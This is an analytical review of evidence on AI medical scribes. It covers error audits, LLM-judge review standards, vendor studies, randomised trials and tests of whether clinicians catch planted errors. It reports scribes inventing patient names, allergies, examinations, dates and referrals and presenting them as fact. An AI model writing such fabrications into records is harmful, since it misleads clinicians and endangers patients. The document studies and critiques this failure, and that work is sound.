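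Of the 142 consultations, 57 came from PriMock57 and 45 from an American collection of simulated visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them it planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the products used audio. The third used the transcript and produced two notes per consultation, each with a different template, which brought the total to 565 notes.

The search for errors was deliberately over-inclusive. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read every note 12 times. In each of the first 11 readings it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors. The same model rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep, and nobody audited the 7,780 it dropped.

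In the next stage, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate finding if there was any defensible case for doing so. They agreed to reject 4,663 candidates and keep 423. They split on the remaining 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those, bringing the total to 618 verified findings.

These findings came from 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3%. The 618 findings include duplicates, because several readings could turn up the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 separate mistakes. The share of notes is the better figure to quote because duplicates cannot inflate it, but it depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British PriMock57 recordings, 28.3% for the American visits and 17% for the consultations that the team wrote.

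None of the products had access to a patient record, and some made up a name when it was inaudible or a date when it was vague. A scribe connected to a hospital's record system would normally have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding the 93 findings about invented identities lowers the share of affected notes to 27.3%, and also excluding the 44 about invented calendar dates lowers it to 24.8%. Together, these exclusions remove only 37 of the 177 affected notes, because the remaining 140 had other problems.

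A clinic with a connected scribe should not expect 24.8% either. Access to the record might not prevent every invented name or date, and it might prevent other errors, such as a wrong medicine in a list. The adjustment is more useful as a warning against ranking the products, because it changes their order. Before the adjustment, Scribe C had the highest share of affected notes, at 42.3%, compared with 40.4% for Scribe B. Afterward, Scribe B had the highest share, at 31.9%, compared with 30.3% for Scribe C. Scribe A had the lowest share both times, but it was given a clean transcript and did not have to transcribe speech.

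### What the scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues sorted most of the findings into 17 groups and estimated the number of separate errors for six of them.

| Group | Verified findings | Estimated separate errors | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | An inaudible name became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | 33 | The note gave half the paracetamol dose that the clinician had specified |
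| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave only the advice |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | Physical findings from a telephone call |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A thumb splint that the clinician had decided against |

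The allergy and medicine group includes the invented aspirin allergy and notes that left out an allergy status the patient had given. Some errors replaced one medicine with another. One medication list included nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, for a woman who took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. Cetraben, a skin cream, was recorded as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Both replacements are real medicines with similar or at least plausible names, so a clinician skimming the list might not notice the errors.

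The invented examinations came from ten consultations whose transcripts showed that nobody had examined the patient. Fox and colleagues had no reliable count of the remote consultations in their collection, so the ten cannot be expressed as a rate.

Other notes recorded plans as completed actions, such as the heart tracing that a clinic had yet to arrange. In another consultation, the clinician discussed a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. All three products made errors of this general type. The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A, with both of its templates, which points to the product's design more than to random failure.

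The thumb splint fit no category in the published schemes that Fox and colleagues used. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Notes from two products recorded the spica as applied. Because the clinician did say the words, this is probably best classed as an alteration. However, a reviewer who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it and might pass the note. All 11 findings came from this one conversation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

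Fox and colleagues graded 476 of the findings as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. These made up 77% of the findings they graded, but earlier stages had already removed most of the trivial errors, so the percentage doesn't apply to scribe errors as a whole.

### How clinicians checked the findings

Two clinicians judged samples of the findings without knowing the models' results. Fox, a physician and the study's lead author, reviewed 21 verified findings and upheld 20. The other was about a patient's reason for stopping a medicine, and Fox thought the recording was too unclear to say that the note was wrong. Hannah Warren-Miell, a doctor with no other part in the study, upheld all 12 findings in a separate sample. Both samples were small, and the confidence intervals are 77% to 99% for Fox's result and 76% to 100% for Warren-Miell's.

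These findings were mixed with 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. Together, they accepted 45 of the 46 alleged errors they saw. The samples contained no deliberately false allegations, so the check can't show whether either clinician would have recognised one. People may tend to agree when they are given a list of alleged errors, each with supporting quotations.

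If the clinicians were right, the models rejected many real errors, and 31.3% is too low by an ordinary doctor's standard. Those 13 candidates came from a pool of 1,697 that the models had rejected. A smaller check gave some support to the models' rejections. Fox reviewed ten rejected omissions, thought eight of the rejections were fair, and could not judge the other two, but saw only part of the note for most of the ten. The checks are decent evidence that most of the 618 findings are real, but poor evidence of how many real errors the models rejected.

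### How one instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues then measured how much of their result came from their own instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes a second time. They changed the review standard but kept the model, settings, notes and transcripts the same.

Under the original instruction, the model had to reject a candidate if it was uncertain or could defend rejecting it. Paraphrases, normal documentation habits, justified inferences and clinically immaterial points did not count as errors. Under the new instruction, the model had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". The team had also saved each model's votes from the census, so it could compare four results for the same candidates.

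| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error | Omissions, as a share of verified errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

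With the new instruction, Claude Opus 5 verified 1,023 candidates instead of 121. It still verified the original 121 and added 902 that it had previously rejected. This raised the share of notes counted as having an error from 28% to 97%, although the scribes' performance had not changed.

Much of the increase came from untidiness, so the 97% does not mean that nearly every note was dangerous. For text under the wrong heading, for example, the share of candidates verified rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. A doctor might well want to move such text before signing, but might also be annoyed to see it counted as a patient-safety failure. Both instructions are reasonable, but one limits the count to errors an auditor could prove to someone determined to dispute them, while the other includes anything a careful colleague would fix.

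The share of candidates verified also depends on how many weak candidates the search proposed. A more cautious search would have proposed fewer, and both percentages would have been higher. The share of notes is therefore easier to interpret, though it too includes only errors that the search found.

Changing the model also had a large effect. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged almost twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. If Fox and colleagues had used only GPT-5.5, their paper's title would have referred to more than half of notes instead of one in three. Adding a second model and a tiebreak left the result very close to Claude Opus 5's, though it made the process look more rigorous.

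The review standard also helps explain why the census conflicts with the staged tests. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in the census, whereas the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compared gave shares of 54% to 86%. The models proposed many omissions, but they verified only 6.1% of those from the dedicated search, compared with 24.6% of fabrications. Checking whether a statement appears in a transcript is fairly straightforward, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement, so an instruction to reject doubtful cases will remove many omissions.

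Another reason is that clinical notes often state the same fact in more than one place. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A reviewer who expects an allergy in the allergy section would still count it as missing from there. LLM judges are also particularly poor at detecting omissions, as Fox and colleagues report in a companion paper. The low share of omissions in the census is therefore weak evidence against the finding that they are the most common error. The 450 notes read by Asgari's doctors also support that finding.

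Some of the disagreement disappears when omissions are counted per note. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission, and the physicians at Davis reported one in 18% of their drafts. The similarity could be luck, since the two groups of reviewers worked in completely different ways, but it would not have been visible from the share of errors that were omissions.

### Where inference becomes fabrication

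Some scribe vendors have also found that their products' error rates depend on how the notes are reviewed. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, all of whom had ties to the vendor they evaluated. Bergman's team compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians who read the same notes without its help found errors in 6.2%.

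The gap could mean that the clinicians missed three-quarters of the errors, or that the software raised many false alarms. Asking more clinicians might not settle which. In a second preprint from the same group, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that many supposed hallucinations are ordinary medical reasoning. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. They used a language model to write notes from 100 anonymised consultations and a second model, an LLM judge, to check each note against its transcript for unsupported claims. When they told the judge to flag anything the conversation did not state explicitly, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. They then told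 it to accept paraphrases, drug synonyms and inferences a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and gave it reference material on medical terms. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators.

Some of the original flags were mistakes. The judge flagged "lisinopril" because the patient said "Zestril", a brand name for the same drug. It also flagged "nausea without emesis", although the patient reported nausea and no vomiting. Clinicians would not call these fabrications, and an audit that counts them will overstate the fabrication rate.

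But the revised standard goes much further than that. In the paper's example, a man has burning stomach pain after months of ibuprofen, and the note suggests considering a referral to a gastroenterologist if his symptoms persist. His doctor said nothing about a referral, but the revised judge accepted the line because medical guidelines recommend one. Ontario's procurement test counted a referral that nobody had mentioned as fabricated content.

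Ontario's rule is better for a medical record. The suggestion may be good medicine, but the plan in a note should state what this doctor decided. The patient could reasonably ask when the referral will happen, and a colleague could assume the doctor had discussed it with the patient. A scribe that fills in the standard plan also makes the doctor's care look more complete than it was.

A less obvious problem in the same note is that it gives the patient a "15 pack-year history", when he said he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year means 20 cigarettes a day for a year, so the number is correct only if he smoked a pack a day, and he never said how many he smoked. The difference could matter because doctors use pack-years to decide who should be screened for lung cancer. The published breakdown of the note's claims does not include this one.

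The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker support for the revised judge than it appears, because the judge and the annotators could have flagged very different claims and still produced similar averages. Vachhani and colleagues would need to report how often the two agreed on individual claims.

The word "strict" is easy to misread here. A strict standard in the Augnito paper counts more of the scribe's output as errors, which raises the error rate, while a strict standard in the census requires stronger grounds for calling something an error, which lowers it. A vendor could truthfully tell a hospital that its product had a low error rate under strict review without making clear which standard it meant.

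Vendors have an interest in a standard that accepts more of what their products write, and Composo has an interest in showing that error rates need independent evaluation. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also point out that regulators do not demand thorough safety evaluations of scribes, so companies seem to gain little commercially from publishing safety data. The published vendor studies are probably not a fair sample of what vendors know.

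### Comparison with human-written notes

A clinician could fairly object that notes written by people contain errors too. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro note that burnout and overload already cause errors that scribes might help reduce. If the notes that scribes replaced had just as many mistakes, a 31% error rate would be a weaker reason to avoid scribes.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) made one of the more direct comparisons in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. All of them had ties to Suki, the company whose scribe they tested. They used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties from October 2024. For each specialty, a doctor who had not been at the visits wrote notes from the recordings and transcripts. Two reviewers then compared each note with Suki's version without knowing which was which.

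The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. They rated the AI notes as more thorough but less accurate and much wordier. Even so, they preferred the AI note overall 47% of the time and the doctor's note 39%.

Reviewers found invented content in one in five of the notes that doctors wrote from a recording, which is surprisingly high. Some of these were probably real mistakes, but others may have been inferences that Augnito's revised judge would accept. Reviewers could answer only yes or no, so the results do not separate the two. The 11-point gap is more informative than either percentage because the same people judged both sets of notes, but it partly reflects the habits of five doctors, one in each specialty. Only 126 of the 930 visits that the team screened were eligible, mainly because it excluded any recording that could identify the patient,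 and those visits may not have been typical.

Suki has since cast doubt on the method. Its paper *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* reports that raters using the same instrument on 84 pairs of notes could not agree on what counted as a hallucination. Palm and colleagues had reported very high agreement on that question, with an index of 0.94 out of 1. Suki has a reason to criticise existing methods because it is exploring its own new rubric, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*. But the criticism also weakens a result its own researchers published, which makes it more credible than criticism of a competitor would be.

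Other comparisons disagree on which notes are better. Asgari and colleagues included notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts, and found slightly more hallucinations in them than in the AI notes but fewer omissions. They also describe their best AI results as better than human performance, citing earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But different reviewers produced that earlier count, and the census shows how much counts can vary between reviewers. The comparison within their own study is sounder, though it used only one small set of human notes.

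*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports on 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Palm and colleagues found the same pattern, but HealthDay reported that the human notes were more thorough in the Veterans Health Administration's staged visits. At Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa, researchers applied the same error categories to AI notes and doctors' handwritten notes from 49 real visits. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* reports that the AI notes outperformed the handwritten ones.

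Part of the disagreement probably comes from the conditions in which clinicians wrote the comparison notes. A scribe will compare more favorably with handwritten notes from a busy hospital than with notes by a doctor who can replay the recording. Checking notes against a recording is also unfair to clinicians who were in the room. A doctor can listen to a patient's chest, say nothing and accurately write "chest clear", but a reviewer with only the transcript would have to mark the statement as unsupported. If a scribe wrote the same words when nobody had mentioned the finding, it would have invented them, even if they were correct.

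Similar error rates would not make AI-written and doctor-written notes equally safe, either. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro ask whether scribes have a different risk profile from people. A tired doctor may forget a detail, while a scribe does not tire but can add a medicine or symptom that nobody mentioned and present it as fact. A colleague who knows the doctor's habits may allow for a sparse note, but a fluent paragraph about a rash on a patient assessed by telephone would give that colleague no warning to be careful.

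Reviewers at Groote Schuur and in the audits by Palm's and Asgari's teams scored unedited AI drafts, as in the staged tests. A doctor's handwritten note is already finished, so comparing the two puts the scribe at some disadvantage.

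## Clinicians' assessments of notes from real visits

The clinician who saw the patient knows things that an audio recording can't capture, such as whether a silent chest examination took place. Asking clinicians to grade drafts from their own visits also costs little, and it works even when the vendor has erased the audio. Several health systems have therefore relied on clinicians' judgement to find errors, in pilots and in a randomised trial. The drawback is that clinicians have to check the drafts from memory rather than against a transcript.

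### The pilot at UC Davis

Thirty-one physicians at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try a scribe in July and August 2024, and they used it for 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to grade ten drafts on each of two days, enough to cover most of those days' visits, but most physicians graded fewer. They graded 356 drafts in total, or 4.7% of the notes. Family doctors and internists graded 83% of those drafts.

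The physician said whether the draft had each of the form's four kinds of problem and graded the possible harm of each one found from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Problem | Drafts with the problem | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 64 (18%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

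About a third of the drafts (32%) had at least one problem rated 1 or higher, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had one rated 4 or 5. Taylor and colleagues reported the second result as 94.7% of notes being free from significant errors. At that rate, a doctor who uses the scribe in 20 visits a day would get about one potentially dangerous draft a day. If the graded drafts were typical, the pilot produced around 400 such drafts in two months.

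The errors rated 5 included a false statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Another draft attached the patient's history to the wrong diagnosis. Among the drafts with errors rated 4, one said a patient had diabetes when they did not, one put the wrong dose of a medicine in the plan, and one left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. None of these errors would look odd on the page. Doctors routinely tell patients to continue metformin, so only someone who remembered changing the dose would notice that error.

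Physicians at Davis gave a 4 or 5 to 22% of the hallucinations and 11% of the omissions. Draper and colleagues had also found in Bristol that a larger share of hallucinations than omissions was serious, but omissions were so common there that they made up most of the serious errors. At Davis, nine hallucinations and seven omissions were rated 4 or 5. That small difference could easily be due to chance, or the physicians could have missed some omissions.

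Some of the grades are hard to reconcile. A false statement that a patient was taking methadone, an opioid often used to treat addiction, scored 3 and the false diagnosis of diabetes scored 4, though another doctor might well have reversed those scores.

The tally treats a 0, the lowest rating, as "no concerns", but the published examples include two errors that physicians rated 0, one of them the invented advice about substance abuse. The 11.5% therefore apparently excludes fabrications that seemed harmless.

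### Memory, choice and belief

Half of the assessments began more than 3.9 hours after the recording ended, and a quarter began more than 21 hours after. Taylor and colleagues point out that same-day grading limits recall problems. It probably does for the main events of a visit, but it helps less with routine details, such as whether one of many patients seen that morning mentioned allergies. Fabrications often concern those details.

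Reading the draft can also change the doctor's memory of the visit, which is what the draft is checked against. A doctor who usually asks about chest pain, and usually hears patients deny it, would accept an invented denial but notice an invented methadone prescription. Hallucination rates based on clinicians' ratings therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous cases. A doctor who has forgotten a remark may also call an accurate sentence a hallucination. Any physician who signed the note before grading the draft would also have had to find fault with text they had recently approved.

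Scribes may make it harder over time for clinicians to assess their notes. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, an account of a research review published in September 2026, some clinicians reported not recognising their own notes, or not remembering the patient at the next visit. Clinicians who write their own notes have to go back over the visit.

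The physicians at Davis also had some choice about what they graded. They had volunteered as early adopters, they could decide when to switch the scribe on, and most graded fewer than the 20 drafts requested. A physician pressed for time might skip a long, complicated note, which would lower the measured error rate, or might fill in the form only when a draft was bad, which would raise it. Nobody can tell from the data which happened more often.

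Physicians can give a draft a clean rating and still be unhappy with the text. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 of their drafts a perfect score, but the typical physician changed about a third of the words in the 21 notes from that specialty that had editing data.

### The survey of British GPs

Clinicians can also give their overall impression of a product without grading particular notes. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports an online survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 were using a scribe. Of these users, 45 (32%) said they encountered errors often or always, and the survey counts 20 of the 141 (14%) as encountering errors with significant to critical implications. Even so, 55% rated the scribe's output as better than standard notes, and 80% said it reduced their documentation time.

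These figures are shares of doctors, so they don't show how many notes contained errors. A GP who finds a small slip in most drafts and one who finds a dangerous error every week might both choose "often". The answers also reflect one product more than scribes in general, since 86% of the users had Heidi Health.

The survey is more useful for showing where errors cluster. The GPs most often named consultations with several people present (38%), complex histories (35%) and consultations in languages other than English (31%). If doctors stop using the scribe in such visits, the notes they later grade will come from easier ones, and the error rate will look lower than it would if the scribe recorded every visit. A hospital that then requires the scribe in every clinic could see more errors than it expected.

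### What the randomised trials measured

A randomised trial is better than a pilot at showing whether scribes save time, because doctors who volunteer for a pilot might have become faster anyway. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Physicians in the two scribe groups had 48,349 visits but used the software in only about 15,250 of them, roughly a third.

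Physicians given Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group cut theirs by 18 seconds without a scribe. The remaining difference of 23 seconds is real but small, and a before-and-after study without a control group would have overstated it as 41 seconds. The saving per scribed note was presumably larger than 23 seconds, since the Nabla group wrote most of its notes without Nabla. DAX, another scribe, made no significant difference.

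The trial measured accuracy with a survey that asked physicians how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. Their answers averaged 2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally". The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns. These answers can't be converted into an error rate, because one physician might use "occasionally" to mean one note in ten and another might mean one in 200. Randomisation makes the trial's time results credible, but it doesn't strengthen the accuracy results, because the control group had no scribe to rate. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

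The University of Wisconsin trial also examined the notes. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 practitioners, mostly physicians, all received Abridge's scribe in one of three randomly assigned waves. Over 24 weeks they wrote 71,487 notes, 38% of them with the scribe.

The team had a random sample of 7,966 notes scored from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and in its list of methods it identifies the scorer as an LLM judge. Accuracy, which covered fabrication and falsification, averaged 4.44, and thoroughness averaged 4.57. These averages don't show how many notes scored low or what was wrong with them. For example, if 28% of the notes had scored 3 for accuracy and the rest had scored 5, the mean would be exactly 4.44 and the spread close to the one the team reported.

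Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* lists among its highlights that practitioners saved time "without loss of note quality". The published quality averages cannot establish this because they include no comparison with notes written without the scribe. The trial did compare the two kinds of note for billing. Professional coders rated how well each note supported the final diagnosis codes, and scribe notes scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for human notes. This score measures whether the note and the bill agree, so a fabricated diagnosis that appeared in both would pass.

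The Wisconsin practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (0.36 hours). The press release from the hospital system UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, gives the reduction in documentation time as 30 minutes. That figure matches the trial's separate result for work outside working hours, which is much less robust. When the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, it fell from 30 minutes to about 11 and was no longer statistically significant. The result for time on notes barely changed in a similar check.

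A co-author of an editorial on the two trials, in a post republished by OncoDaily, put the time saved across all three products at 7 to 22 minutes a day, but warned that some of these figures might be too high because the trials relied on activity logs from the record system. The range fits a larger, non-randomised comparison at five American academic centres. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that clinicians there who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than those who did not. The effect on exhaustion was clearer. In Wisconsin, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale.

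### Why a trial without serious harm is weak reassurance

Neither trial was designed to measure harm. Their outcomes, such as minutes per note or a burnout score, change for nearly every participant, so a few dozen practitioners per group are enough to detect a difference. Harm to a patient from a false sentence is much rarer. Even if nobody had missed a serious case, finding none in 15,250 scribed visits would be compatible with a true rate as high as one in 5,000. At that rate, the 11.5 million encounters in Canada's national programme would have included more than 2,000 such cases.

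A trial would also be unlikely to catch every case of harm, because somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to a sentence in the record and realise that the scribe invented it. An aspirin allergy that a scribe made up in November may matter only when the patient has chest pain three years later in another hospital, where the doctor would see an ordinary allergy entry. Both trials had ended by the spring of 2025, too early to record harm that takes years to appear.

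The Wisconsin team built a monitoring system, partly because vendors can update a scribe without telling the hospital. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes how the system tracked sudden changes in time spent in notes, work outside working hours, and the share of notes written with the scribe. An update that made drafts obviously worse might change these figures, because practitioners would spend longer correcting the drafts or stop using the scribe. But if an update produced more plausible fabrications and practitioners believed them, all three figures could stay the same.

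Before the trial, an audit of the notes found that the share of diagnosis codes with adequate support in the note had dropped from 79% to 35% after a change to a note template. The share recovered once the team had redesigned the template and retrained the users. The workflow caused the problem, not the language model, but measuring it required comparing the notes with the codes.

### The evaluation across NHS sites

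The largest British evaluation stopped scoring the notes. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 17,452 encounters that used Tortus AI's scribe between May 2024 and April 2025. The sites included a general practice, a mental health service, an emergency department and the London Ambulance Service. Observers at five sites timed clinicians first without the scribe and then with it.

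In an earlier phase, with 98 families at the children's hospital, the team had scored notes and letters on an 18-point checklist. The scribe did not consistently improve the scores, and agreement between scorers was very poor. Some scorers may also have been able to tell which documents a machine had written. For the main evaluation, the team decided to replace the scoring with surveys and interviews asking clinicians about quality. The evaluation's four hypotheses concerned time with the patient, the length of the encounter, and the experience of clinicians and of patients, but not errors in the notes.

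The team was right to distrust its checklist scores, but clinicians' opinions of their own notes are no more reliable. The disagreement among the checklist's users was visible because several people had read the same documents. When clinicians assess the accuracy of their own notes, no second reader checks them, so any disagreement stays hidden. Reviewers would probably have agreed more on a narrower task, such as checking a sample of drafts against transcripts for invented medicines and examinations, than they did when judging overall quality.

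The evaluation reported that the median share of an appointment that clinicians spent wholly on the patient rose from 70% to 86.5%, and that emergency staff saved 47 minutes of documentation per shift, at least twice what the randomised trials found per day. Emergency departments differ from outpatient clinics, so some of the gap may be real. But the clinicians tried the scribe second, and at the five timed sites they had first been trained in the product and its templates. There was also no control group to show how much would have changed anyway. The evaluation nevertheless projects £658 million of extra capacity for emergency departments across England. It does not estimate how many false statements would enter the record in the same visits.

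### Satisfaction and safety in the published research

In November 2026, Yesil wrote in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* that health systems were "measuring user satisfaction while ignoring basic patient safety". This claim is based on a scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026, only four of which were randomised trials. Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but formal audits of accuracy were rare, and almost no study of a scribe in routine use had graded errors by the harm they could do. Researchers who did audit notes found substantial error rates, including recurring omissions.

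Yesil's wording slightly overstates that evidence, because the review counted published studies and a hospital may audit its notes without publishing the results. "Ignoring" is also inaccurate for Davis, where the physicians graded harm in every draft they assessed. Still, the criticism describes the published literature well, and others had reached similar conclusions. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, August 2025) called the effect on patient safety a major unexamined area and repeated an earlier warning that nobody was systematically collecting data on clinical errors due to scribes. The Edinburgh review found only 27 relevant articles, 13 of them empirical, and Medical Economics (2026) described the evidence on risk as limited relative to the pace of American adoption.

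The *Lancet Digital Health* review proposes a checklist in two tiers. The first requires technical testing and a defined list of error types before a hospital deploys a scribe, and the second requires long-term safety monitoring afterwards. The 52 studies rarely reported conditions such as room noise and microphone position, although both affect the transcript's accuracy.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, an evaluation in a single medical group, had clinicians audit a random selection of their own notes and concluded that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. Choosing the notes at random was an improvement on letting clinicians pick them. The paper also argues that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary and differ between products. That argument is weak, because the reviewers in the staged tests knew nothing about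 how the products worked and still found errors by comparing each draft with the words spoken. A health system could do the same for a random sample of real visits if its vendor contract and its patients' consent allowed it to keep the recordings long enough for someone to listen to them.

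## Experiments on whether reviewing clinicians catch errors

Health systems rely first on the clinician who signs a note to catch its errors. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out that this works only if clinicians are good at reviewing drafts and actually review them, and they argue that published research on scribes establishes neither. Researchers can test how well clinicians review drafts by planting errors in them and counting how many remain after review. The best-known experiment of this kind used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, not visit notes.

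### Planted errors in replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. In a simulation, each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, edited them as they saw fit and sent them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One got the name of a medicine wrong, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

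In an experiment with AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages, at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only one physician corrected all four errors. The average physician missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary of the paper, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

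If at least 65% of physicians missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged, then at least 20%, or four or more physicians per error, changed the draft but left in an error that could hurt the patient. These physicians had read the draft closely enough to want to improve it.

*Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) reports Raj Ratwani as saying that 75% of physicians miss the error. Ratwani directs the human factors centre at MedStar Health, where some of the researchers work. The average miss rate was two-thirds, but only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis draft, so he was probably quoting that result. The gap between 65% and 75% is two people in a group of 20. His broader argument, that people are bad at watching for occasional errors and so a human reviewer is not a safeguard in all circumstances, doesn't depend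 on which figure is right.

The experiment is an indirect test of scribes. The four errors were bad or outdated advice, not the invented events that a clinician reviewing a scribe's draft has to notice. The physicians also had no visit to remember, whereas a doctor who has just seen a patient might well spot an invented examination that a stranger would accept.

Other differences suggest that scribe errors could be harder to catch. The physicians could compare each reply with the patient's message, but a clinician usually has no written record of the visit to check the note against. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) also contained errors, whereas physicians at Davis found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of scribe drafts. Biro and colleagues suspect that the run of good drafts had already made their physicians less attentive, and a longer run between errors would presumably have a stronger effect.

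Clinicians can also discard a drafted reply more easily than a drafted note. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. A clinician who dislikes a drafted reply can write two lines instead, but one who rejects a scribe's draft has to write up the whole visit from memory. I would treat the two-thirds figure as good evidence that review can fail badly, but not as an estimate of how often it fails for scribe notes.

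### A small test with the source on the screen

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, came closer to testing how clinicians review scribe notes. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 summaries that a language model had written, some from simulated conversations between doctors and patients and some from hospital records. With the source text in front of them, they highlighted important content that the summary had left out and then edited the summary. They used software that flagged possible errors in 37 of the 75 reviews and worked without it in the other 38.

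Working alone, the three clinicians found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote an average of 47% of the sentences that the source did not support. One clinician found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third 20%.

Another language model, GPT-5, had listed the errors beforehand, and the clinicians evidently judged importance differently. They highlighted about 33 passages per review, and only 15% of those matched an omission on GPT-5's list. Some of the "missed" omissions may therefore be details the clinicians considered unimportant. The 47% is also doubtful because one clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would remove some unsupported sentences without anybody noticing that they were wrong.

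The test conditions favored the clinicians, who knew they were looking for errors and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound on what human readers catch. It also cites a test in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words, which is easier than looking for missing facts. The radiologists caught 61.8% on average, with individual scores ranging from 42% to 92%.

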